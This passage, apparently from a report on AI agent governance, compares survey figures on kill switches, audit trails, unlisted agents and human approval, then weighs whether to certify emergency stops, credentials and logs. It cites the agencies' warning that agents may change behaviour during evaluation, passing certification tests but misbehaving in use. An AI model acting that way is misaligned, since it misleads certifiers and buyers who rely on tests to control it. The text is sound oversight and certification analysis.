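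Kiteworks' newer *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), which covers 459 respondents from the second quarter of 2026, has a more useful comparison. It found AI in production at 64% of organisations and a formally deployed kill switch at 30%. Even if all the organisations with a kill switch also had AI in production, more than half of those with AI in production would lack one.

The earlier survey put the share with a kill switch at 40%. It seems unlikely that a quarter of them removed it within months, so the fall probably reflects a different sample or the stricter wording "formally deployed". Kiteworks (2026) also scores kill switches only as yes or no, so the retailer's faulty button would presumably count as a yes.

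The evidence on tracing is more limited. In ISACA's poll, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. In Kiteworks' first survey, 33% of organisations lacked audit trails good enough to serve as evidence, and 61% had logs scattered across systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reported that 68% can't clearly tell AI agents' activity from human activity. Such an organisation could have complete logs and still not know which entries belong to its agents.

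An assessor should look for unlisted agents before testing the listed ones, because nobody can shut down an agent they don't know exists. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of enterprises had agents they hadn't known about. It surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, The Paypers reports. The alliance is a non-profit, but vendors pay for some of its research, and Token Security, whose business is securing such agents, commissioned this survey.

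The surveys' figures on human approval appear to disagree, but both can be true. Only 36% of ISACA's respondents said that people approve most AI actions beforehand. In the Token Security survey, according to TechIntelPro, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier ones, and another 24% kept a person in the loop for most tasks. At the invented retailer, people approve 1.5% of requests, so it would answer "no" to ISACA's question and still belong to the 53%.

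### Whether to certify these controls now

Certificates are already common among agent suppliers. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standard for only five of the 30 agents, but they found nothing on outside testing for 23. The usual certificates and audit reports, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, cover a company's general security, so a supplier can have both even if nobody outside the company has checked whether its agent stops when told to.

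A certificate for the three controls would help buyers most with the things only a supplier can provide. One assessor could test the emergency stop on the supplier's computers for a thousand customers who couldn't test it themselves. Voluntary disclosure hasn't filled this gap, and Staufer and colleagues suggest structured requirements may be needed. Certification would also force companies to measure their stopping time. In ISACA's poll, 56% didn't know theirs, and many of them could find out in an afternoon.

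The main argument against certification is that tests of agents aren't good enough yet. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that existing evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions. They call reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible" with such gaps. They also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so an agent could behave well when tested for certification but badly once a customer uses it.

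Certificates also go out of date when a supplier changes the model or adds a tool. The guidance doesn't say how fast a stop must work, so a certifier would have to invent a limit. If suppliers had a say, the limit might be an hour, and buyers might then treat an hour as safe. Green's objection to human oversight policies also applies here, with the certificate in place of the reviewer.

Commercial checklists can depart from the guidance they are based on. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* presents the analyst firm's own framework of 39 controls as the way to meet the six-agency guide, and offers clients sessions on it. Kiteworks writes that the guide "effectively requires" a centralised AI data gateway, a product Kiteworks sells. The agencies recommend a centralised policy decision point that checks each request,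 and the retailer's enforcement point could do that without a new purchase. Assessors can use such checklists to save time, but they should trace each item to the guide before recording a failure.

The objection that tests are immature applies mainly to the model. Nobody can yet certify that an agent will resist every hidden instruction, and no product certificate can show that the retailer's employees read what they approve. But the emergency stop, credentials and log permissions are ordinary software that assessors already know how to test. It makes sense to certify these now, as long as the certificate gives a measured result and doesn't describe the agent as "safe" or "compliant".

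A hypothetical supplier's certificate might state that the assessor stopped release 31 of the agent 20 times with five sub-agents running, that the last successful call came no more than four seconds after the button press, and that every service refused the old credentials. The certificate should include the number of trials, because a button that fails one time in ten still has a 12% chance of passing all 20. It should lapse when the supplier changes the model, the tools or the hosting. The retailer would also have to repeat the test with the credentials it issued, since the certifier never had them.
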